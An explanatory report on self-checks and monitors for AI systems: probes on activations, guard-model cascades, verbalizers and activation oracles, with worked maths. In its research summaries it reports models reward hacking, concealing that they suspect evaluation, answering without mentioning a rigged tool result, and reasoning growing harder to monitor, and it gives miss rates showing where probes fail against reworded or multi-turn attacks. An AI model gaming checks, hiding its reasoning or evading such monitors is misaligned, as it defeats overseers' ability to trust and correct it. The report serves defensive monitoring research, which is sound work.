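# Self-checks before an AI system responds: internal state, influence on users and consequences of actions

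## What is a self-check, and where in an AI system can it sit?

In a self-check, an AI system examines its own response or action before the response reaches anyone or the action takes effect. The model itself may do the checking, or a small component that reads the model's internal state may do it. Such checks are possible because computing an output and delivering it are separate steps, both in chatbots and in AI agents (programs in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out). Researchers use many names for this idea, including self-monitoring, self-critique, guardrails and metacognition, and use them inconsistently.

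In this report, a candidate is a response or action that the system has fully or partly formed but not yet sent or carried out. A gate is the component that turns a check's result into a decision about the candidate. An outside monitor is a separate model, program or person that examines the system without sharing its weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) or its internal state. A judgment is prospective if it comes before the response exists and retrospective if the response is already complete. Reviewing a finished draft is therefore retrospective, even though the user has not yet received it.

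Two cases show why the placement of a check matters. In the medicine case, a user tells a chatbot that they feel well, plan to stop taking a medicine their doctor prescribed, and want encouragement, not a lecture. A cheerful reply could please the user and contain no false statements or forbidden words, but the user could be harmed by acting on it, since some medicines are dangerous to stop abruptly. In the database case, a coding agent tidying a company's customer records prepares a command that deletes 200 duplicate accounts. The command does what the user requested and its text doesn't mention invoices, but years earlier an engineer configured the database so that deleting an account also deletes every invoice attached to it.

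### How a language model produces output

A language model first splits its input into tokens, units of text that are often fragments of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which takes up four tokens in one of Meta's Llama models. The model maps each token to a vector, a long list of numbers, which a series of layers then refines. The vectors at the intermediate layers are the model's activations. At each position in the text, the model can draw on activations from earlier positions but not from later ones. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the input and runs the computation again.

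The software usually picks each token partly by chance. It samples from the probabilities, sometimes after discarding all but the most likely tokens, according to the glossary in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026). The same prompt can therefore lead to different replies, so a check that runs before the first token applies to a range of possible replies, and the user will get only one of them.

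When a model comments on its own draft, it generates the comment's tokens by the same procedure it used for the draft, with the draft as part of the input. The comment may be accurate, but the model could have arrived at it by reading the draft as any other reader would. Nothing in the procedure guarantees that the comment describes the computation that produced the draft.

Most current models also write at length before they answer. According to OpenAI's developer guide to reasoning models, a model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of "reasoning tokens" before its visible response. Some models reason again between pieces of visible text and between tool calls. Developers who use the models through OpenAI's programming interface pay for these tokens but do not receive their text, so the checks they build cannot use the reasoning.

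After the reasoning, the model produces either visible text or a tool call. A tool call is also text, in a fixed format that names an operation and its arguments. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". It emits the request, and other code executes it. The developer's own program executes the tools that the developer defines, so it can check a call before running it. Tools such as web search that run on Anthropic's servers have usually finished by the time the developer receives the response, so a check on the developer's side comes too late to stop the call.

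### Four points where a check can run

**Before the first token.** At this point the check can use the conversation and the activations that the model computed while reading it. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes a check that reads a single refusal score from the activations at the last token of the prompt. If the check stops the model here, the user sees none of the reply. The weakness is that a harmful request does not always lead to a harmful reply. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) includes an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts, all of which a simple phrase-matching rule had counted as answers. Only 13 of them gave harmful help, so a check that blocked all 135 prompts would have been mostly wrong about the replies. Most of the others were partial or sanitised replies, or refusals in unusual wording.

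*ForeSight* (2026) sets its task one step later, after the model has generated its first token. A predictor receives the model's activations at that point and has to predict how an external evaluator will label the complete reply. Training the predictor requires finished replies, but once trained, it makes its prediction before the rest of the reply is written.

**During generation.** A check can also run at every token. The detector in *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) reads activations throughout generation and scores the intent of the query, the safety of the response and the risk of invented facts. Most chatbots show each token as soon as it is generated, so a user may read harmful words before the check reacts. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sanitize Your Responses*, average the estimated probability of harm over a window of recent tokens and interrupt the reply only when the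 average crosses a threshold. Averaging reduces false alarms but delays the interruption. Checking hidden reasoning eases the problem because users have not seen the text yet. *SecReason* (2026) scans the code drafts that a model writes while reasoning. When a rule finds a vulnerability, the system inserts a warning into the reasoning, which prompts the model to repair the draft before delivering it.

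**A check on a finished draft** can examine the whole text and notice what it leaves out. But the system must hold back the reply until the check ends, and Fu and colleagues object that this adds delay and prevents the system from streaming the reply.

**Before a tool call executes**, the candidate is an exact command with exact arguments. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) places its safeguards here and gives each one the agent's current plan along with the proposed call. Checks built for conversation are poorly suited to this position. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives the example of `rm -rf /`, a command that tries to delete every file on a machine. The verdict of a text classifier such as Llama Guard depends on the words around the command, when the important fact is that nobody can undo it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) points out that even a good check can evaluate only the actions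 that pass through it, and that agents can reach the outside world by routes other than the tool-call channel.

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper on robots, describes a general trade-off in when to intervene. Earlier intervention stops unsafe behaviour sooner but has less concrete context to work with. The two cases both support this, but in different ways.

| Check point | Medicine case | Database case |
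|---|---|---|
| Before the first token | The user's plan and the wish for encouragement are in the prompt; no reply exists | The task is in the prompt and sounds routine; no command exists |
| During generation | A congratulatory opening suggests where the reply is heading | The reasoning may mention accounts, but has no cause to mention invoices |
| Finished draft | The absence of any warning is now certain | The command is complete and looks correct |
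| Before a tool call | Does not arise, since the reply is only text | The check can query the database for linked records before anything runs |

### How to measure a check

Most checks produce a score, and most studies summarise the scores with the same few numbers. Suppose a check scores ten candidates for harmfulness. Four are harmful and score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The other six are harmless and score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. If the gate stops everything above 0.5, it stops three of the four harmful candidates and one of the six harmless ones.

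Recall is the share of harmful cases that the check flags, here 3/4, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 1/6, or about 17%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false positive but lowers recall to 50%.

AUROC is the probability that the check scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so it does not depend on the threshold. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the example, four harmful and six harmless candidates make 24 pairs. The harmful candidates at 0.9 and 0.8 each outscore all six harmless ones, the one at 0.6 outscores five, and the one at 0.3 outscores four. That is 21 of 24 pairs, or an AUROC of 0.875.

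None of these numbers reflects how rare harmful replies are. If 100 of every 100,000 replies were harmful, a gate with 75% recall and a false positive rate of 1/6 would catch 75 of them but also stop 16,650 harmless replies. Researchers therefore often fix a small false positive rate first and then compare recall. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) does this for checks that read a response token by token, using 813 unsafe responses from an existing test set. At a false positive rate of 5%, the paper's own detector, ToRA, caught 83.6% of them, a dedicated guard model caught 84.7%, and SingProbe caught 71.8%. SingProbe did better than both on another test set, but the same language model had labelled that test set and SingProbe's training data, which may have helped SingProbe. A ranking from a single test set deserves some caution anyway.

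### Who checks, on what evidence, with what authority

The designer of a self-check has to decide at what point it runs, who or what does the checking, what evidence the checker receives, and whether the result is binding.

There are four common options for the checker. The model can write its answer and a verdict on it in the same pass. A developer can give the finished draft back to the same model with a fresh prompt to review it. A probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations, can run during generation. A separate model can also check the answer. These options differ considerably in how much computation they need. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) notes that a probe attached to the generating model reuses activations the model has already computed. Replaying the response through a different model to get activations takes an additional run.

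The evidence can be just the draft's text, or it can include the conversation, stored facts about the user, the hidden reasoning, the activations, the state of the system that an action would change, and a forecast of the consequences. Gathering more evidence can take too much compute. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary language. The verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads, so running it over each token of a long transcript is impractical.

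Whether a self-check can stop a response is separate from how accurate it is. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes software that can run probes on live traffic in two ways. An inline probe runs as part of the generation process and can abort a request before the next token. An asynchronous probe works from a queue and only reports what it finds. If it falls behind, it loses data but doesn't slow generation. The same classifier could be used either way, but it could stop a response only when run inline.

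Checkers fall on a range from "self" to "outside". A verdict the system produces in the same pass as its response is at the "self" end, and a person or an unrelated model is at the "outside" end. A probe is a separate program, but this report counts it as a self-check because it depends entirely on the system's own activations. A reviewer with a fresh prompt is harder to classify because it has the same weights as the system that wrote the draft but none of the conversation in which the draft was written.

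That difference has measurable effects. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write code patches and then rate whether the patches were correct. The ratings were retrospective, but a real system could still reject a patch at that stage. When a model rated a patch in a fresh context, presented as material from the user, its ratings separated working patches from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.89 when the model rated the patch in the same turn it wrote it, and to 0.92 when the patch appeared as the model's own previous turn. Telling the model that it had written the code did not by itself cause the bias. A fresh context can therefore move a self-check some way towards the outside end without a change of model, but the check still shares any blind spots that come from the model's weights.

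### Monitoring and control

A check that detects a problem may still change nothing. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), a psychology paper on how people manage their own memory, divides thinking into an object-level, which does the task, and a meta-level, which holds a model of the object-level. Monitoring passes information up to the meta-level, and control passes information down to start, continue or stop what the object-level is doing. Nelson and Narens call a mechanism with monitoring but no control "spylike". An asynchronous probe that only writes to a log fits that description well.

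Control can also work as intended but rely on inaccurate monitoring. In an experiment that Nelson and Narens report, people were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it. They stopped when they felt sure, but recalled only 49% of the items on the test.

Language models show the gap in the other direction. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to rate their chance of solving a problem before starting and their confidence after answering. Both ratings predicted correctness, but the models did not consistently reason for more or less time on problems they rated as doubtful. The researchers then fitted a small decision rule to the two ratings on 100 separate problems and used it to choose between accepting an answer and ordering another attempt. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the solver, accuracy on 1,859 questions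 rose from 48.3% to 56.9%. Part of that gain must come from extra computation, since the average cost per question rose from $0.29 to $0.78. But a method that always made four attempts and combined them cost $1.42 per question and reached only 53.7%, so the ratings also contributed to the gain.

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 20 models by asking them after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. Five models kept at least 95% of their answers, whether right or wrong. Eight withdrew wrong answers markedly more often than right ones. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers, nearly all of them correct. Cacioli reads the behaviour of the five models that kept nearly everything as consistent with monitoring without control, but the test cannot distinguish this from being unable to tell which answers are wrong. A further task asked models to choose, before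 responding, between answering, taking a hint and declining. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had been the most selective about withdrawing answers afterwards, chose to answer directly 98.6% of the time, so a model's skill at judging its finished answers is weak evidence that it can judge whether to attempt one.

### The gate

The gate is where monitoring becomes control. In a simple notation, it is a function

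G(x, y, h, ô) → proceed, revise, withhold, ask or hand over

where x is the context, y the candidate, h the activations and ô the predicted outcome. "Ask" means putting a question to the user, and "hand over" means passing the decision to another person or system. Any of the inputs may be missing. Before the first token there is no y, and ô is available only if something makes a forecast, as a predictive guardrail does for actions.

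Existing systems implement parts of this scheme. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) trains a separate guard model, which makes it an outside monitor, to review each tool call before it runs. Its x is a stored fact about the user, the task, the type of application and the history of earlier actions; its y is the proposed call; it uses neither h nor ô. It returns execute, ask or refuse, and an adjustable threshold sets how readily it asks. The safeguards in *GuardianAgentBench* can pass a call, block it or send corrective feedback for another try, and they alert a human once the retries run out. *When Do Model Internals Help?* compares three ways to handle a flagged text response: replacing it with a refusal, asking for a safe rewrite, and generating it again while pushing the model's activations more strongly in a safer direction.

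In the medicine case, x includes a plan to stop a prescribed drug, which would be enough to alert a careful reader. A gate that searches y for prohibited content will still return "proceed", because y contains none. "Revise" would be the obvious result if ô included an estimate that this reply makes the user more likely to stop the drug. In the database case, even a perfect reading of x and y would not help, because the rule that deletes the invoices is in the database's configuration. Unless some part of the system checks the configuration and includes the loss in ô, the gate has no basis for asking.

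## How can a system read its own internal state while it writes?

The activations h take less compute to obtain than any other input a gate can use, but they are thousands of raw numbers that nobody can read directly. To interpret them, researchers mainly use probes, which turn the numbers into a score, and verbalizers, which turn them into sentences.

### How a linear probe works

The simplest kind of probe is linear. To build one, developers collect exchanges between users and the model and label each exchange 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not. They run every exchange through the model and record the activations at each token. They then fit one weight for each number in the activation vector, plus a constant, so that the weighted sum comes out high for harmful exchanges and low for harmless ones. If h_t is the activation vector at token t, w is the list of weights and b is the constant,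 the probe computes

z_t = w · h_t + b

p_t = σ(z_t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t))

The expression w · h_t means that the probe multiplies each number in the activation by its weight and adds up the results. The probe then adds a constant, and the sigmoid function σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the activation had only three numbers, (0.5, −1, 2), with weights (2, 1, 1.5) and a constant of −1. The total would be 1 − 1 + 3 − 1 = 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88. During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the labels and gradually adjusts the probe's weights to shrink the difference, without changing the language model.

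*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe of this kind built for Anthropic's Claude models. The probe joins the activations from every layer into one long vector, and it performed worse when given fewer layers. It still needs very little compute. The paper estimates that an all-layer probe on Google's open model Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations to read the same token, some 21,000 times as many.

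### Why one token should not stop a reply

The labels describe whole exchanges, but a check that runs during generation has to score unfinished ones. Suppose two exchanges share a harmless opening, but only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the opening, because half the exchanges that begin this way are labelled harmful. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting each token's training error in proportion to e^(z/τ), where z is the probe's score at that point and τ is an adjustable constant. Tokens with low scores then add almost nothing to the total error, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange adds a large error, so training discourages false alarms. This matters in use because a single alarm blocks the rest of the reply.

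Like Fu and colleagues, they also average the scores over a window of recent tokens, in this case the latest 16:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

A probe that judges each token separately has 1,000 chances to raise a false alarm in a 1,000-token reply. Suppose that 15 tokens in a row score −3 and the next scores +10, perhaps because it names a poison in an essay about history. On its own, the last score gives a probability above 0.9999 and would end the reply. Averaging all 16 scores gives about −2.2, which is a probability of 0.10. Sixteen consecutive tokens at +2 would give 0.88. Harmful instructions usually span many tokens, so the evidence for them should persist.

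In deployment, an exponential moving average replaces the window:

e_t = α z_t + (1 − α) e_(t−1)

The software stores only one number, e, and the constant α sets how fast old scores fade. Cunningham and colleagues also trained probes without the averaging, without the weighting, and without either. Each of these missed more attacks than the probe with both.

### A probe as the first filter

The production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its probe scores every exchange while the model is writing. If the score crosses a threshold, a separate classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, also reads the exchange. The final score combines the self-check and the outside monitor, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe's score and 0.45 on the classifier's.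 Since a flag from the probe only triggers this second check, the designers could set the threshold low without causing the system to refuse many harmless requests.

In a test from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the system ran on production traffic in a shadow deployment, alongside the live service. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%.

Anthropic also hired people to look for ways past the system. They made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They wanted a single method that would extract detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The testers found one such method, but none that worked on all eight questions.

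The table compares the system with three alternatives. An exchange classifier is a separate language model that reads the user's prompt and the reply together as the reply appears.

| System | Computing cost, previous generation = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation: separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
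| Exchange classifier on all traffic | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is the firmest of these results. The system with the probe uses less than a fortieth of the compute needed to run an exchange classifier on all traffic. The ranking by vulnerabilities is much less certain because it depends on few events. Testers found one vulnerability in the final system, two in the exchange classifier and five in the system with two classifiers. At the previous generation's rate, they would have found between three and four in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one is encouraging but could partly be luck.

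Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that an earlier paper reported for its own system. In their own comparison, however, the previous generation refused only 0.073%. The probe greatly reduced the computation the safeguard needed, but both systems without a probe refused less than the final one.

### Why a probe and a text classifier complement each other

Although the classifier uses thousands of times more compute than the probe, the final score gives them nearly equal weight because they tend to be wrong about different exchanges.

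Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attack tests. Each check scored the replies token by token, as it would during generation. The researchers compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two external classifiers, the one based on Haiku 4.5 and another about a third of its size. They set each check's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary conversations. The probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks, fewer than the smaller classifier and slightly more than the larger one. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

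They then measured how closely the checks agreed when ranking the exchanges from least to most suspicious. The probe and the larger classifier agreed less than the two classifiers did. The larger classifier was therefore more likely to catch an attack the probe missed than if the two had worked the same way. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier worked substantially better than using either alone, while averaging the scores of the two external classifiers brought only a modest gain.

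The researchers chose the mixing weights using the same exchanges on which they reported results, which slightly inflates the combinations' scores, but an equal mix did almost as well. All three checks learned from the same kind of data, so the difference probably comes from their inputs. A text classifier uses only the words, while the probe uses what the protected model has computed about them. A developer who already has a text classifier may gain more from adding a probe than a second text classifier, and the probe takes almost no extra computation.

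### Predicting the answer while the model is still reasoning

Probes can also read the reasoning that comes before an answer. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) tested whether a probe could predict from the activations during this reasoning whether the final answer would be safe. The paper used five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, three from the s1.1 series and two that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its larger model R1. Developers had taught these models to reason but then gave them no further safety training, and the models often complied with harmful requests.

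The researchers gave each model harmful requests from standard safety tests and let it reason. They then cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model answer from that point. An automatic judge labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The probe received the last layer's activations at the end of a sentence, compressed to 50 numbers. The researchers compared it with models and people that were given the text of the reasoning instead, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, several trained text classifiers and seven computer science graduate students.

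Chan and colleagues scored the methods mainly by F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) and has a maximum of 100. They treated safe answers as the positive class, so a high F1 means that a method was good at finding the minority of cases in which the model would refuse. PR-AUC summarises precision and recall over all possible thresholds. The table gives results for one test set, StrongReject, with reasoning of up to 500 tokens.

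| Model | F1, probe | F1, best text method | PR-AUC, probe | PR-AUC, best text method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 69.1 | 52.1 | 73.3 | 58.7 |
| s1.1-14B | 54.8 | 46.8 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| s1.1-32B | 75.1 | 66.6 | 83.1 | 76.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.3 | 44.0 | 52.7 | 53.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.0 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 61.1 |

The probe had the highest F1 score on all five models. With s1.1-7B, it also had the highest F1 on two other test sets, by 71.1 to 52.0 and by 73.7 to 65.0. On PR-AUC, however, it had a clear lead on only two of the five models, and a text classifier did better on both DeepSeek models. The claim that activations beat text is therefore well supported for some models but depends on the measure for others.

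The text can mislead because reasoning often points towards both refusing and answering. In one example, a model wrote that the request was illegal and that it should not respond, then gave the instructions. The graduate students also found the task difficult. Those who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who had seen none, and in interviews they described relying on irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning.

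The probe made all these predictions without seeing any of the answer. To test how early it could make them, the researchers let s1.1-7B reason for up to 4,000 tokens. After 30 to 40 sentences, the probe could predict an answer 50 sentences further on with an F1 of about 50 to 60. After five sentences or fewer, F1 was between 35 and 40. Surprisingly, probes trained specifically to look ahead did worse than probes trained only on complete reasoning, whose F1 rose steadily from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end. Chan and colleagues conclude that a reliable prediction needs about half of the reasoning.

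The score of 50 at the start suggests that much of the signal is already present once the model has read the prompt. It also suggests that an early probe result alone would be a poor reason to end a reply, though it could be a good reason to run a slower check. The experiment tested neither policy, since the researchers only made predictions and never interrupted the model.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) studies agents that game the measure of success instead of doing the task, for example by copying a remembered solution when told to solve the problem themselves. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, found this in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the test and on which of three leading open models it used. The rates are high partly because the definition is broad. The company's probes of the models' activations caught cases that language models reading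 the agents' reasoning had missed. The study did not repeat Chan and colleagues' experiment, but it also shows that activations can add to what the written reasoning reveals, in a setting far from harmful requests.

### What happens when the input changes

A probe is trained on one set of examples and then has to work on whatever users send. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) examines how well probes still work after that change. The probes were built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using the activations that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash computed while processing the prompt, so the check ran before the first token of a reply.

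They trained most of the probes without any long prompts, because including them made training 22 times as expensive. They then tested the probes on prompts often more than 900,000 tokens long, on conversations that became harmful over several turns, and on harmful requests that another model had reworded to make them harder to detect. For comparison, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash itself to classify the prompts.

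| Check | Missed: short | Missed: long | Missed: several turns | Missed: reworded | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 14.2% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
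| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The plain linear probe caught most harmful short prompts but almost no harmful long ones, because it averages the scores of all the tokens. Suppose a harmful request takes up 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000. If those tokens each score +10 and all the others score −1, the average is −0.999, practically the same as for a harmless prompt. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily, but it had the same problem here.

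Using only the highest-scoring tokens causes the opposite problem, because a longer prompt is more likely to contain a misleading spike. One probe of this kind missed none of the harmful long prompts but flagged 82% of the harmless ones. The moving average in the second row only partly fixes this. Its α was 0.5, so a token four places back counted for one sixteenth as much as the current one, and a short spike could still dominate. The probe that used this average flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

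The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and then uses the highest-scoring window. This is close to the approach that Cunningham and colleagues took for replies, and it largely solved the problem of length. On short prompts, the selected probe missed 8.6% and the attention probe missed 10.0%, but the attention probe missed 88% of long prompts. A developer who tested only on short prompts could easily have deployed the attention probe.

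The new design did not solve the problems caused by the other changes. It missed 26% of the harmful conversations with several turns and 42% of the reworded requests, about twice as many as the language model did. This is partly because the researchers chose to weight a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack when they set the thresholds. But they also say that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

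The great advantage of the probes is again that they cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as the language model. When the researchers used the probe for the clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google used the findings to put probes into the public versions of Gemini.

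### Turning activations into sentences

A probe detects only the property that its designers chose and labelled. Using parts of the model that already respond to a topic can avoid the labelling. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked out single neurons by looking at what makes them fire. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Even with this method, someone had to decide in advance to look for harmful text.

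Activation verbalizers remove that requirement as well. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. The verbalizer, V, receives one activation vector and writes a short explanation of it. The reconstructor, R, receives only that explanation and tries to recover the original vector. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two vectors:

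L = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

If R comes close to h, the explanation must have carried information about h, because R had nothing else to work from.

Training has two stages. The verbalizer and the reconstructor both begin as copies of the model under study, and an untrained copy produces nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word. In the first stage, the researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise many text snippets. They trained the verbalizer to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor to recover the activation from the summary. After this stage, the reconstructions captured about 30% to 40% of the variation among activations. In the second stage, the verbalizer writes explanations, and reinforcement learning rewards those that lead to better reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns from the same explanations.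 This raised the figure to between 60% and 80%.

The reward doesn't require explanations to be true or even readable. When the researchers skipped the first stage, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while their reconstructions kept improving. With that stage included, the explanations stay readable but contain many made-up details. For example, a verbalizer given a passage about Korean historical records named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training.

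Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme of a text were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and that claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more often true than claims that appeared once. They could establish this only for claims about the input text, which anyone can look up. No comparable check exists for claims about what the model was planning or suspecting, which are the claims that would be most useful for a safety check.

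There is indirect evidence that such claims can be right. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet, the explanation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions of the explanation back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet differently, most often with "mouse" or "house". So before the model wrote the second line, the explanation already reflected something that influenced it.

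In another test, they looked for signs that Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated. They read explanations for 50 random tokens in each finished transcript. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts showed such signs, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected this. In one evaluation, though, the method found less awareness than the model had expressed openly, apparently because the 50 tokens seldom fell on the relevant passage.

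These results were retrospective, and one case suggests that a verbalizer would not always give advance warning. A user asked Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a calculation tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The verbalizer's explanations referred to deception at the token where the model gave its answer but not at earlier tokens, so a check running during generation would have found no sign of deception before the token it needed to stop. A separate analysis of the model's computation indicated that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on that result. The researchers take this to mean that the model registered the mismatch as it answered and had not planned to deceive anyone.

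### Asking an activation a question

A gate usually needs the answer to a specific question, which a verbalizer's free description may not address. Karvonen and colleagues use the name "activation oracle" for a model that takes an activation and answers a question about it, such as whether it represents the conversation as a test. Developers train an oracle on activations paired with questions whose answers they already know. For instance, they might instruct a model to talk about quantum mechanics, record its activations in the conversation that follows, and train the oracle to answer questions about that conversation from the activations alone. Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles answer better if they first learn a more general task, such as reproducing the text that led up to an activation.

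An oracle seems better suited than a verbalizer to a gate, because a developer could ask it one fixed question at one chosen token, but the wording of the question can distort its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simply rewording a question could shift the scores by 10% in either direction. In one case, involving a request about bypassing electronic locks, the oracle confidently explained the model's behaviour with an invented story about memorable brand names. The researchers consider such inventions harder to recognise than a verbalizer's, because the question gives the oracle something plausible to build a story around. They add that their simple training method, which used a single narrow set of questions, probably made both faults worse.

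Anthropic is nevertheless putting more effort into reading activations. Its interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand fully how neural networks work, but now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that written reasoning may become a poorer guide to what models are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

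### A correlate is not an intention

It is easy to read too much into a probe's output. Training finds the combination of activations that best separates examples labelled 1 from those labelled 0. If the harmful examples tend to share an innocent feature, the probe may learn that feature. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, as one would expect if it had partly learned to detect technical chemistry or biology. Chan and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own work, where the activations predicted unsafe answers but may not have caused them.

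Goodfire found the internal signal for reward hacking by comparing average activations on simple coding examples. To rule out an accidental match, it then searched internet text for the passages that triggered the signal most strongly. One was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests rather than in ordinary use, and another was about an image-translation program that hid information to cheat at its task. The signal therefore does seem to track the idea of gaming a measure. But it can appear both when a model games a test and when the model reads about somebody else doing so, and a gate cannot distinguish the two cases from the score alone.

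Causal experiments like the one with the rhyme can show that a signal influences what the model writes. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it still reveals little about the model's purpose. For many gates that hardly matters, since a gate should block instructions for making a weapon whatever the model's purpose. It matters more when the gate's decision depends on whether the model is deceiving someone or has made an honest mistake.

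In the medicine case, even the correlate is missing. A cheerful reply about stopping a prescribed drug contains nothing that a probe for weapons or cyberattacks is built to detect. To build a probe that would detect such a reply, developers would need many examples of replies that left users worse off, labeled by someone who knew what the users did next.

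## Can a model notice its own internal state unaided?

Asking the model directly would be simpler than using probes and verbalizers, which are extra components that someone has to build, train and run. Before releasing a reply, a system could ask the model a question such as "Is anything unusual affecting this answer?" and pass the response to the gate. This would need no labelled examples, and one question might cover problems that nobody had thought to build a probe for.

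A self-check of internal state only helps if the model's answer depends on what is happening inside it. Language models learn from text in which people describe their thoughts, so a model can write a convincing description of an inner state it does not have. A report counts as introspection only if it is caused by the internal state it describes. The model could instead have made the report up or inferred it from visible text, and conversation alone cannot show which of these happened.

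### How concept injection works

Researchers can check a model's report of its internal state if they know what that state is, and the surest way to know is to create it. Lindsey (2026) does this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* using concept injection, a method Anthropic first published in October 2025.

The method needs a vector that stands for a concept, such as bread. Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer, at the last token before the reply. Subtracting the average activations for the same prompt with other words removes what the prompts have in common:

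v = a(bread) − average of a(other words)

The software then adds this vector to the model's activations while the model processes a different prompt:

h′ = h + α v

The constant α sets the strength of the injection. For example, if the activation is (1, 0, 2), the vector is (0.5, −1, 0) and α is 2, the new activation is (2, −2, 2). The injection doesn't change the text that the model receives.

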